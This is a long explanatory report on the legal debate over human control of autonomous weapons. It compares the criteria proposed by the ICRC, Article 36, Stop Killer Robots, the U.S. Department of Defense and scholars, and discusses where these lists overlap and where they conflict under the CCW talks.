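# Merging the competing lists of criteria for human control of autonomous weapons

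## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the idea of human control

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Since 2013, governments, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, have tried to spell out what people must know, decide and be able to do for such a weapon to count as under human control. They have published dozens of lists of criteria, which overlap, use different words for the same requirement, and in places conflict.

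### What makes a weapon autonomous

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under this definition. It may hold its own course, but a pilot watches the video feed, picks the target and fires. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) pointed out that a person controlled the use of weapons at all times on the drones then in the news.

A loitering munition that searches for radars works differently. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The munition circles there while its receiver compares incoming signals with a stored description of a type of radar. When a signal matches, the munition dives on the source. The crew chose the area, the time of launch and the type of target, but not the particular radar, and they could not have said beforehand exactly when or where the strike would come.

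The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first issued in October 2025, uses the term "target profile" for the stored description of a target. A profile can consist of a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed, a weight or a sound. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine has a sensor and a very crude profile (anything heavy enough), so the ICRC counts it as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, along with some guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, as well as software that only advises a human. The characterization that governments agreed in September 2026 adds the step of identifying a target and, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, depends on what a system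 can do.

Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly under tight conditions. According to the ICRC, they usually target missiles, radars and warships, civilians are generally absent or kept out of the area, and a human operator supervises almost all of the systems in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The conditions are loosening as militaries invest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and weapons for a wider range of targets.

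### The rules that govern an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules.

*Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. They also may not target soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless.

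*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule of *precautions in attack* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that minimize civilian harm. If they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, they must do what they can to cancel or suspend the attack.

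Each rule calls for a judgement about particular circumstances, but at launch the user of the radar-hunting munition cannot weigh the harm from a given strike, because nobody yet knows which radar the weapon will hit. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike that could occur, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and ensure that all of them would be lawful.

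How hard that is depends heavily on the target. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine, and the submarine remains a military objective from one hour to the next. Utility trucks that soldiers have taken over are harder to distinguish, since fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one to fire may look much alike to a sensor.

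Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and whether one launch amounts to one attack or several. In the ICRC's view, each engagement of a specific person or object is a separate attack, and each begins at activation, because the human assessment has to come before that moment. The definition matters because much of the debate concerns control over "individual attacks", and whether a commander had such control depends on what counts as a single attack.

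The law also imposes duties in peacetime. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that this duty arises again when a modification changes how the weapon functions, which could happen through machine learning alone. Some states, including Türkiye, have never joined the protocol. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye insists that each state conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

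### The Geneva forum and its consensus rule

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its bans and restrictions on specific weapons are in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Binding rules on autonomous weapons could be added as another protocol.

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, which has discussed the subject formally since 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said during preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh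 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years, held many informal consultations and adopted a report on 4 September 2026.

The parties decide by consensus, so even a majority cannot pass a proposal if any party objects. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 70 parties, already a majority, favoured negotiating binding rules. At the Review Conference that November, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The conference nevertheless gave the experts two more years of work and left the legal form of any instrument undecided. The Turkish news channel Anews (2026) said the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate. Russia had also delayed the formal discussions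 at the outset by refusing to approve the agenda, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

Text adopted by consensus has a standing that no campaign group's list can have, because even states that do not want new law have accepted it. But any of those states could have blocked a line it disliked.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Official documents mentioned human control over autonomous weapons before 2013, including a 2012 United States Department of Defense directive. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the weapon-review clause. The group used it in a 2013 report on British policy, with a first short list of criteria that the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* summarises as information, action and accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative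 Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with moving human control to the centre of the debate, and note that the group wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff later set out the reasoning in a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016). They start from two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without knowing what is going on, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. These premises rule out two extremes, but Roff and Moyes deliberately left the line between them open for negotiation.

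The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. It was a major theme at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and by 2016 the ICRC was describing human control as the overarching issue in the debate. Jonathan Kwik (2022) finds in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that both supporters and opponents of the weapons use the phrase.

Horowitz and Scharre early on distinguished two schools of thought on meaningful human control. The first holds that it adds no new obligation and is a principle for designing and using weapons so that their users can obey existing law. The second, which Horowitz and Scharre label maximalist, treats it as a separate legal principle on a par with distinction and proportionality, so a weapon could satisfy every current rule and still be illegal.

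Defenders of that second position have to explain what the current rules miss, and Horowitz and Scharre collected three of their possible answers. A malfunctioning weapon might strike the wrong target and leave nobody legally accountable. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage might be a moral decision that people ought to make, even if a machine could make it lawfully. And a weapon that is lawful when it works might fail on a scale no earlier weapon could, engaging one wrong target after another.

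Horowitz and Scharre warned that without some definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They added that any definition has to fit the weapons people already accept. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has a few seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and processors, and leaves a computer to guide the missile. They assumed that this pilot has meaningful control. A standard the pilot failed to meet would also condemn much of ordinary air combat.

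### The rival wordings

Diplomats have since argued over nearly every word. The adjectives differ mainly in how firm a minimum they suggest.

"Meaningful" signals that a human presence is not enough and that the person must understand what they are doing. Roff and Moyes also use the word to mark a concept that still needs a collective definition, though they often write "human control" alone. Campaigners still use the word, and Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on systems that humans cannot meaningfully control.

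The word "appropriate" implies that the right amount of human involvement varies. The American directive of 2012 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2022 a group of 70 states used a broader phrase at the United Nations, "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". Governments that think existing law is sufficient can easily accept the word, because it lets the amount of involvement depend on the circumstances and sets no minimum of its own.

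"Effective" emphasizes results. When the ICRC asks for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in good time, it is concerned with whether the supervisor could stop a wrongful strike. An operator who understands the weapon thoroughly may still react too slowly to stop one.

The GGE chair's drafts from 2025 and early 2026 use the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This makes explicit that control may vary with context, but raises the awkward question of how far. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the term acknowledged that in some situations people may exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. If so, the crew of the radar-hunting munition could satisfy the requirement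 at launch. Some observers regard the overall shift in vocabulary as a loss. The programme of the September 2026 session, on the website of the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side event whose title includes the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The choice of noun matters as much. "Control" suggests a continuing hold on the weapon, perhaps through a live link, while "judgement" suggests a decision, which a commander can make hours earlier and in another place. Many texts, including the text of September 2026, use both words, but pairing them does not settle what they require. Türkiye put on record that the pair creates no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia calls human control important for compliance with the law and wants each state to choose its forms and methods.

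### Criteria, and what a merged list would be for

People need criteria to know what to do, and a different adjective does not supply them. A criterion is one item on a list of what human control requires, such as "the commander understands the weapon". Some criteria concern a person's knowledge, others the machine's behaviour, the place where it operates, or the arrangements for holding someone responsible afterwards. They also differ in strength. When Kwik gathered statements from 2013 to 2021 for his merged framework, he included any condition whose proponent called it necessary for control, a precondition or key element of it, or merely something that would contribute to it. A condition that merely contributes to control is much weaker than a necessary one, and anyone who puts both in one list has to decide how to treat them.

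Drafting law is the most obvious use for a merged list. Kwik observes that claims such as "human control promotes compliance with IHL" cannot be proved wrong until someone says what human control consists of. Once the components are fixed, lawyers can check whether existing law already requires each one, and under which provision. The components that existing law does not require would be the subject of a new treaty. Some scholars whom Kwik cites suggest that the absence of meaningful human control could make a weapon illegal in itself. No court or ministry could apply that rule without knowing the components.

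Weapon reviewers need the list while a design can still change. A reviewer under Article 36 of the protocol has to anticipate how a system will behave in its normal or expected use. With criteria about predictability or the operator's ability to intervene, the reviewer could test for these properties and engineers could design for them. EJIL: Talk! argues that states may also have to review sensors and analytical software that may feed data to an autonomous weapon without being weapons themselves, because the 2026 characterization is loose enough to include them.

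Commanders would be under the most time pressure when using the list. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the officer about to launch the radar-hunting munition must already answer for every strike it might make. A usable list would set out what that officer needs to find out about the weapon and the area, which limits to put on the weapon's targets and flight time, and what to do first.

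## What the main lists require and where they overlap

At the CCW meeting of experts in Geneva from 11 to 15 April 2016, Article 36 and the ICRC (2016) each provided a paper on what human control consists of. The two organisations have similar aims and their lists are more alike than most, but combining them still takes some work. The lists that campaigners, governments and scholars have written since then differ more.

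### Two lists from April 2016

Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

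Moyes explains most of these terms. Technology is predictable if users can expect it to respond in certain ways. It is reliable if it is not prone to failure and is designed to prevent any failures from causing outcomes that users should avoid. It is transparent if the people who use it can understand how it works. Information about the outcome includes the side effects a commander wants to prevent. Information about the technology includes the target profile and the type of warhead, because a wide blast calls for a different assessment from a narrow projectile. Accountability covers the commander and the wider system that builds and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

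Moyes argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce control. But a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. He sets no limit in hours or square kilometres.

The ICRC listed five points:

- predictability of the weapon in the circumstances its users intend or expect
- reliability in those circumstances
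- human intervention in how the weapon functions, during development, deployment and use
- knowledge and accurate information about the weapon's functioning and the context of use
- accountability for the weapon's functioning after its use

The ICRC presented the five points as considerations that others had suggested and as avenues for future work. Elsewhere in the same paper, it named eight factors that affect whether a weapon can comply with IHL: its task, the type of target, the environment, its movement, the time frame, its ability to adapt, its reliability, and whether a person can supervise and deactivate it. The ICRC added that many of these also matter for human control, and that limits on tasks, targets, time and space largely account for the control people have over existing autonomous weapons. A list that copies only the five points leaves these limits out.

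### Matching the two lists item by item

Two items from different lists can make the same demand in different words, overlap in part, or be incompatible as written. An item in one list can also have no counterpart in the other.

Article 36's four elements contain nine requirements, three of which closely match the ICRC's list. Both organisations want the weapon to be predictable in the place where it will operate, and both want the user to have accurate information about the technology and the context.

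Four more demands overlap only in part. On reliability, Article 36 asks for a weapon that fails harmlessly, while the ICRC, in explaining the term, mentions robustness to failures and vulnerability to malfunction or hacking. A munition that seldom breaks down but explodes wherever it falls might satisfy the ICRC's wording but would not satisfy Article 36's. Article 36 lists human judgement and later intervention as separate demands, and requires both to be timely and to apply to the weapon's use. The ICRC has a single item on human intervention, which starts with development, so an engineer who programs the weapon counts as intervening. On accountability, the ICRC refers to the weapon's functioning after use, while Article 36 explicitly extends responsibility to the system that produced the weapon and the information.

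The remaining two demands appear only in Article 36's list. One is transparent technology, which Jonathan Kwik uses in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* as his example of an item the ICRC lacks. Transparency is easy to confuse with the user's knowledge of the weapon. Suppose trials show that a munition chooses the right type of vehicle 98 times in 100, but nobody can explain how its software tells vehicles apart. A commander who has read the trial results has accurate information about what the munition does, but the technology is not transparent. The other demand is that the user know the outcome sought. The ICRC may have taken this for granted, since a commander normally knows the aim of an attack, but anyone merging the lists would still have to decide whether to include it.

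None of the nine conflicts with anything in the ICRC's list, so this pair is an easy case. Even here, merging the lists means splitting some items and rearranging others, and thirty lists would make 435 pairs to compare. Kwik concludes that comparing criteria in isolation exaggerates the differences, and he groups the criteria into broader elements instead.

### Lists written as treaty rules

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) is a briefing paper by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Docherty drew on international discussions and earlier publications and sorted the components of human control into three groups.

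Decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the surroundings and how the system functions, including what it might identify as a target, and have enough time to deliberate. Technological components concern the weapon, which should be predictable and reliable, be able to relay relevant information to the operator, and allow a person to intervene after activation. Operational components can limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and against which types of target, as well as how much time passes between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

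The treaty would contain a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, and positive obligations built from these components. It would ban systems that by their nature lack such control, for example because they are too complex for users to understand. It could also ban systems that target people, "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". Docherty bases this last ban on human dignity, not on a criterion of control. She considers dignity violated when a machine kills people on the basis of their weight, heat or sound.

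The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has kept this structure. In October 2025 it told a committee of the UN General Assembly that it wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, and singled out systems without meaningful human control and systems that target people (Stop Killer Robots 2025). Commenting on the GGE chair's draft in March 2026, it said that a key component of control is an adequate understanding of a system's effects in context, which depends on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Some of these terms are new names for old demands. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) uses "explainability" for the operator's understanding of how the system functions. Traceability, usually the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, is not listed separately in the 2019 components.

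On 12 May 2021, the ICRC also turned its list into proposed law, recommending binding rules with two prohibitions and four kinds of limit (ICRC, 2021). It had called for international limits since 2015 but had left open whether they should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices.

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects or explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person or object. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that apply force to people. Its ethical reason is the loss of human agency in decisions about life and death. Its legal reason is that a person's protection from attack depends on behaviour that no target profile can standardise.

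For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed these limits:

- on types of target, for instance only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships
- on duration, area and scale of use, so that the user can foresee the effects of a specific attack
- on situations of use, for instance only where no civilians are present
- on the interaction between human and machine, so that someone can supervise the weapon and intervene in time

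In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC tightened some of these rules and qualified others. In 2021 it had given military objectives by nature as an example of permitted targets, and it now permits no others. A limit on scale is now a separate item that includes the number of engagements. Human supervision is now required only "to the maximum extent feasible", and a weapon that cannot meet this condition must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

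The ICRC would now ban a weapon that its users cannot understand or explain, so it has in effect adopted Article 36's demand for transparent technology, which was missing from its 2016 list. Accountability was one of the ICRC's five points in 2016 but is not among the rules it now proposes, and the 2025 paper leaves the subject outside its scope.

### The American directive, the British position and a two-part test

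American policy rests on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. The department summarises it in four requirements. The first, carried over from 2012, is that a weapon's design must leave its users an appropriate level of human judgement. Second, people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Third, the weapon must have demonstrated its performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions. Fourth, any artificial intelligence in the weapon must conform to the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI.

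The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in each decision to strike, although Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is a common belief. The United States also does not accept "human control" as the standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American delegates told the GGE in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing IHL does not require human control and that it could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. At the 2026 session they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

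The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would happen if a revision shortened testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Such changes would affect two of the four requirements, so a comparison based on the 2023 wording may be out of date.

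The British position is mainly about whether new law is needed. Kwik cites a 2020 British paper as evidence of the broad support for human control. According to the campaign group UNA-UK, the government has no fully autonomous weapons, does not intend to develop any, and regards existing IHL as sufficient. The promise not to develop such weapons gives commanders no criteria to apply to other weapons. UNA-UK also objects that Britain's threshold for "fully autonomous" is permissive, which would make the promise easier to keep. The Cove, an Australian Army website, treats the British formula as distinct from the American one.

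The legal scholar Thilo Marauhn offered a much shorter test in 2018, which Kwik quotes. It defines meaningful human control as guaranteeing cognition and volition. Cognition is the decision-maker's knowledge of the consequences of decisions and acts. Volition means that the intent comes from human involvement and remains there, "either through supervision, programming or deployment". This test is permissive, since a person can supply the volition by programming or deploying the weapon, without watching it afterwards. The test has no separate item for accountability.

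### The lists side by side

In the table, "partly" marks an item that an author covers only in a narrower form, by implication, or in another part of the same text. A dash marks a missing item. The American column follows the department's four-point summary, and the directive's detailed provisions may cover more.

| Criterion | Article 36, 2016 | ICRC, 2016 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019 | ICRC, 2021 and 2025 | U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 | Marauhn, 2018 |
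|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User understands the weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| User understands the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Partly |
| User knows the outcome sought | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Weapon is predictable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or banned | Partly | Partly |
| Weapon is reliable | Yes, and fails safely | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in realistic conditions | – |
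| Design lets people understand it | Yes | – | Yes, or banned | Yes, or banned | – | – |
| Human judgement before force | Yes, timely | Partly | Yes, with time to deliberate | Partly | Yes, at "appropriate levels" | Partly |
| Human role during development | – | Yes | – | – | Partly | One option |
| Weapon sends information to operator | – | – | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Human can intervene after launch | If it operates for long | Yes | Yes | Where feasible | – | One option |
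| Limits on duration and area | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Limits on types of target | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Limit on scale or number of strikes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| No civilians in the area | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| No human targets | – | – | Possible ban | Yes | – | – |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Care and compliance with the law | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |

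When two lists both have a plain "yes" in the same row of the table, they usually require the same thing in different words. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asks that operators know what the system might identify as a target, and Article 36 asks that users know its target profiles. A commander would have to find out the same thing to meet either requirement. Reliability is an exception. The campaign takes it to mean that the system performs consistently, which does not cover Article 36's criterion that the system fail harmlessly or the ICRC's concern about hacking.

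The criteria most often overlap only in part. For example, the row on intervention after launch contains one conditional demand, two unqualified demands, one that applies where feasible, and Marauhn's option. Four criteria each come from a single source. Only Article 36 includes the outcome sought, only the Pentagon includes care and compliance with the law, and only the ICRC includes the limit on strikes and the exclusion of civilians.

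The table shows few outright incompatibilities because a dash means only that a list does not address the criterion. They appear when an author says that something is sufficient or unnecessary. Two pairs of positions could not be combined in a single text. Marauhn accepts programming or deployment as a sufficient source of volition, while the ICRC requires supervision wherever it is feasible. The United States denies that the law demands human control, while the campaign wants a treaty to require it.

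Article 36 treats accountability as a component of human control, but Stop Killer Robots treats it as a result. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE that accountability is possible only if there is meaningful human control. The campaign therefore has no reason to list accountability as a component, and the dash in its column does not mean that it considers accountability unimportant.

### What governments proposed in September 2020

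Governments' own statements provide a larger sample. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), written with the Harvard clinic, compares the proposals made at the GGE's session of 21 to 25 September 2020. Delegates from 56 of the convention's 125 parties at the time took part, and 46 states spoke. *Areas of Alignment* draws on their statements and the chair's summary, and sorts the proposals under the three headings of the 2019 treaty elements.

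At least 30 of the 46 speakers used the term "human control", as did the Arab Group in a joint statement. At least 16 of the 30 referred to "meaningful human control". Support for specific criteria was thinner, or at least fewer delegates mentioned them:

- At least 12 states said that people must understand how the system functions. Argentina also wanted them to be able to explain its errors afterwards.
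- A "large number" asked for predictability and reliability, and the researchers name eight as examples.
- Eight named states, among them France, Germany and Sweden, supported limits on time and area.
- At least 13 objected to using autonomous weapons against people.
- France and Finland wanted communication links between the weapon and its operators.

Human Rights Watch also found wide support for human intervention after activation but did not give a count. Argentina wanted a person to be able to abort an operation at any point. Ireland, citing a joint paper with eight other states, wanted people to be able to interrupt or deactivate the weapon's autonomous functions, and to prevent it from redefining its mission without human approval.

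The researchers concluded that governments had identified many of the same elements of control, and that these closely matched the campaign's. The match deserves some caution because Docherty's paper supplied both the categories for sorting the statements and the standard of comparison, so demands that fitted its categories were the easiest to notice. Russia did not take part in the meeting and later denied that it had any official status. The counts are minimums, however, because a delegate who did not mention predictability in a short speech may well have favoured it.

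Delegates also differed over what people should control. Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force. Argentina, Costa Rica and South Africa wanted control over both force and weapons systems. Most delegates who addressed the question referred to weapons systems, often across their whole life cycle. The choice affects the criteria, because control over a weapons system can include decisions made in a laboratory years before a war, while control over the use of force mainly concerns the attack.

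### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

Authors can claim that an item is necessary, sufficient or contributory. There is no human control without a necessary item, and a sufficient item guarantees control on its own. A contributory item increases control, but a weapon that lacks it might compensate in some other way.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says that none of its components is sufficient alone and that each can enhance control. It leaves for further analysis which of them a treaty should make prerequisites. Article 36 says that its elements "cumulatively contribute" to control, but also that each must pass a test of sufficiency before control as a whole is sufficient. On that view, a weapon needs some minimum of every element, and more of one cannot fully replace another. Moyes does not say where the minimum lies. He asks how far apart a group of fighting vehicles can be before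 a commander knows too little about the area to make a legal assessment, and answers that the law alone does not settle it.

The ICRC's 2016 points were suggestions, but its 2021 and 2025 prohibitions set necessary conditions, since a weapon that people cannot understand or predict would be illegal however short its flight. The ICRC proposes its limits on other weapons as a "combination", so it is not entirely clear whether every limit must apply to every weapon. The American requirements are mandatory for the Pentagon's weapons, but the Pentagon does not offer them as a definition of human control. Marauhn comes closest to claiming that his criteria are sufficient, because he reduces the question to cognition and volition.

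Even a single text can contain more than one of these claims. Human Rights Watch writes that each component contributes to control and none is sufficient, but a few pages later it calls the technical components "necessary but not sufficient". Those components include the ability to intervene after activation, so a weapon without that ability could be acceptable under the first wording but not the second.

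Suppose, for example, that the crew of the radar-hunting munition cannot call it back after launch. Under the campaign's 2019 paper, a small search area and a short flight might compensate. Under a text that makes technical components necessary, the munition fails whatever its search area and flight time. For Article 36, the answer depends on how long the munition flies, since a capacity to intervene may be necessary only for longer operations. The ICRC's current rules would allow it if supervision was not feasible and the munition could destroy itself and met the other limits. All four texts contain an item on human intervention, so a table that recorded only whether each text had one would make them appear to agree.

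### Keeping every item, or only the shared ones

The simplest way to merge the lists is to keep every item that appears in any of them. For the six columns of the table, this gives 17 criteria. No single list requires all of them. The ICRC's current position touches on 13, and the American summary on five.

Few governments would accept the resulting list. It would rule out weapons that target people, an idea that at least 13 of the 46 speakers supported in 2020, and it would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It would also require a communications link through which an operator could intervene. The ICRC noted in 2016 that communicating with underwater weapons is particularly difficult, and in 2021 it listed being able to continue an attack when the enemy jams communications as one of the military reasons for wanting autonomy. A state that buys autonomous weapons for that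 reason will not agree to make the link compulsory. The CCW decides by consensus, so one such state could block the list.

A union of the lists also doesn't settle how the items relate. It would list the user's understanding of the weapon and the transparency of the weapon's design as separate entries, without indicating whether meeting one helps to meet the other. Where two authors make incompatible demands, it would include both and give a reviewer no way to choose between them.

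The intersection keeps only the criteria that all the lists share. If only full matches count, no criterion in the table qualifies. If partial matches also count, two do: the weapon is predictable, and a person exercises some judgement before it applies force. The crew of the radar-hunting munition would satisfy both by deciding to launch it and knowing that it dives on one type of radar. But these criteria don't limit the search area or flight time, and they don't require the crew to check for houses beside the radar or anyone to be able to stop the munition.

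The outcome depends heavily on which lists are included. Without Marauhn and the American summary, the other four columns share seven criteria, including the user's understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, intervention after launch, and limits on duration and area. That would be a fairly useful list, but it would leave out the United States, whose consent the Geneva forum needs. Comparing more lists cannot shorten the combined list or add to the criteria that all the lists share.

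A compromise would keep the items that most authors share. Few items would probably qualify if half of the 46 speakers in the September 2020 figures had to have mentioned them. The term "human control" would qualify, since at least 30 speakers mentioned it, but the operator's understanding of the weapon would fall short with a recorded minimum of 12.

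## Requirements that cannot all be met at once

Some lists require what others expressly leave optional. The ICRC's rule, for example, requires supervision, while Thilo Marauhn's two-part test allows it but does not require it. These criteria could not both go into one treaty, but a commander can satisfy both in a single attack by launching the weapon with a supervisor watching it.

### A test for real conflict

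Two lists conflict when a particular weapon on a particular mission cannot satisfy both. The commander must then violate one of the lists or call off the mission. If the weapon can satisfy both, the lists differ in their rules but not in what the commander has to do.

Any test of whether all the lists can be met at once has to assume a fixed mission. No list obliges anyone to attack, so a commander could otherwise comply with all of them by not using the weapon. Even with the mission fixed, the result can vary from one mission to the next. Suppose one list requires a live link to an operator and another says that a link is unnecessary. A munition with a link satisfies both where radio reception is clear. But if the enemy jams every frequency the munition can use, no munition can satisfy the list that requires a link, so the two lists conflict.

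None of the lists from Article 36, the ICRC, the campaigners, the Pentagon or Marauhn forbids a link or requires a weapon to target people or learn in flight. On each of these points, one side requires or prohibits something that the other leaves optional. A weapon that meets the stricter standard usually meets the other too, so an engineer or commander who wants to be safe can follow the stricter list.

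A government deciding whether to sign a treaty also has to consider the weapons it may want later. A navy may keep an operator beside every gun it owns and still object to a rule that makes the operator compulsory. The rule would change nothing this year, but in ten years' time it would stop the navy from using a gun without an operator against missiles that do not exist yet, and perhaps against an enemy that never signed. The ICRC describes a similar reluctance over anti-personnel mines, which some military powers will not renounce before their potential adversaries do.

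### Does a person have to take part in real time?

The main dispute is over what Jonathan Kwik calls linked control, a live connection through which the weapon sends information to an operator and the operator can redirect it or call it off. Several authors oppose making linked control a strict legal requirement, and Kwik kept it in his framework only with a caveat. By contrast, he observes in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that authors who left other components off their lists generally did not oppose them.

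Kwik puts the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta and the ICRC on one side. Chengeta wrote in 2016 that humans must take part in decisions in real time. Kwik includes the ICRC because of a statement from March 2019, which is milder. The ICRC (2019) told the GGE that weapons must remain under human supervision, but that users must be able to cancel, suspend or modify an attack "where feasible".

The objectors are not uniform either. Kwik lists iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, as an objector and cites its statement from September 2019. But in another statement to the GGE that year, iPRAW included options for intervention in its own concept of human control. Kwik also cites one article by Alan Schuller on both sides.

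The case for a compulsory link has four premises:

- Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful.
- Between launch and strike, circumstances can change enough to make a lawful attack unlawful.
- Only a person can judge whether that has happened.
- After launch, a person can act on that judgement only through a live link.

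The duty to cancel an attack is in Additional Protocol I, and the ICRC also counts it as customary law. The difficulty is the word "feasible", because a crew that launches a munition without a link cannot cancel the attack and could argue that cancelling was never feasible. The ICRC rejects this argument on the grounds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. Its reply is strong against a crew that left a linked munition in store, but weaker if the only alternative was an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either.

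How much circumstances can change depends on where the weapon goes and how long it operates. The legal scholars Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda, whom Kwik also lists among the objectors, distinguish "positive control", the capacity to abort or redirect a weapon after launch, from "procedural control", the limits set beforehand. If those limits are tight enough, little can change before the strike, and an operator would have no reason to cancel it. Van den Boogaard and Roorda call the commander's decision to use the weapon in a given context the "ultimate failsafe".

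The ICRC partly agrees. In 2019 it said that a weapon whose user cannot cancel an attack would probably be unlawful where circumstances are reasonably likely to change enough to matter, which implies that such weapons could be lawful elsewhere. But it expected limits alone to be enough only in the narrowest circumstances, because most battlefields are unpredictable. This part of the dispute is largely a factual question about how many places are empty and static enough for limits alone to work.

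Few people on either side would leave the legal judgement to a machine, but they disagree about when a person has to make it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes prior control, in which people make the moral decisions before a problem occurs, from real-time control, and notes that several people may exercise control at different moments. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that a human still makes the decision to launch, but that this decision may become broader and more like a policy, which software then carries out against individual targets.

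The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, also among Kwik's objectors, require that a system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Having people watch the weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. The condition is still not easy to meet. For example, commanders have a compelling reason to spare a soldier who surrenders, and a weapon that cannot detect surrender does not respond to that reason.

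Almost by definition, a person needs a communications link to intervene late, but having one does not guarantee the operator a real chance to use it.

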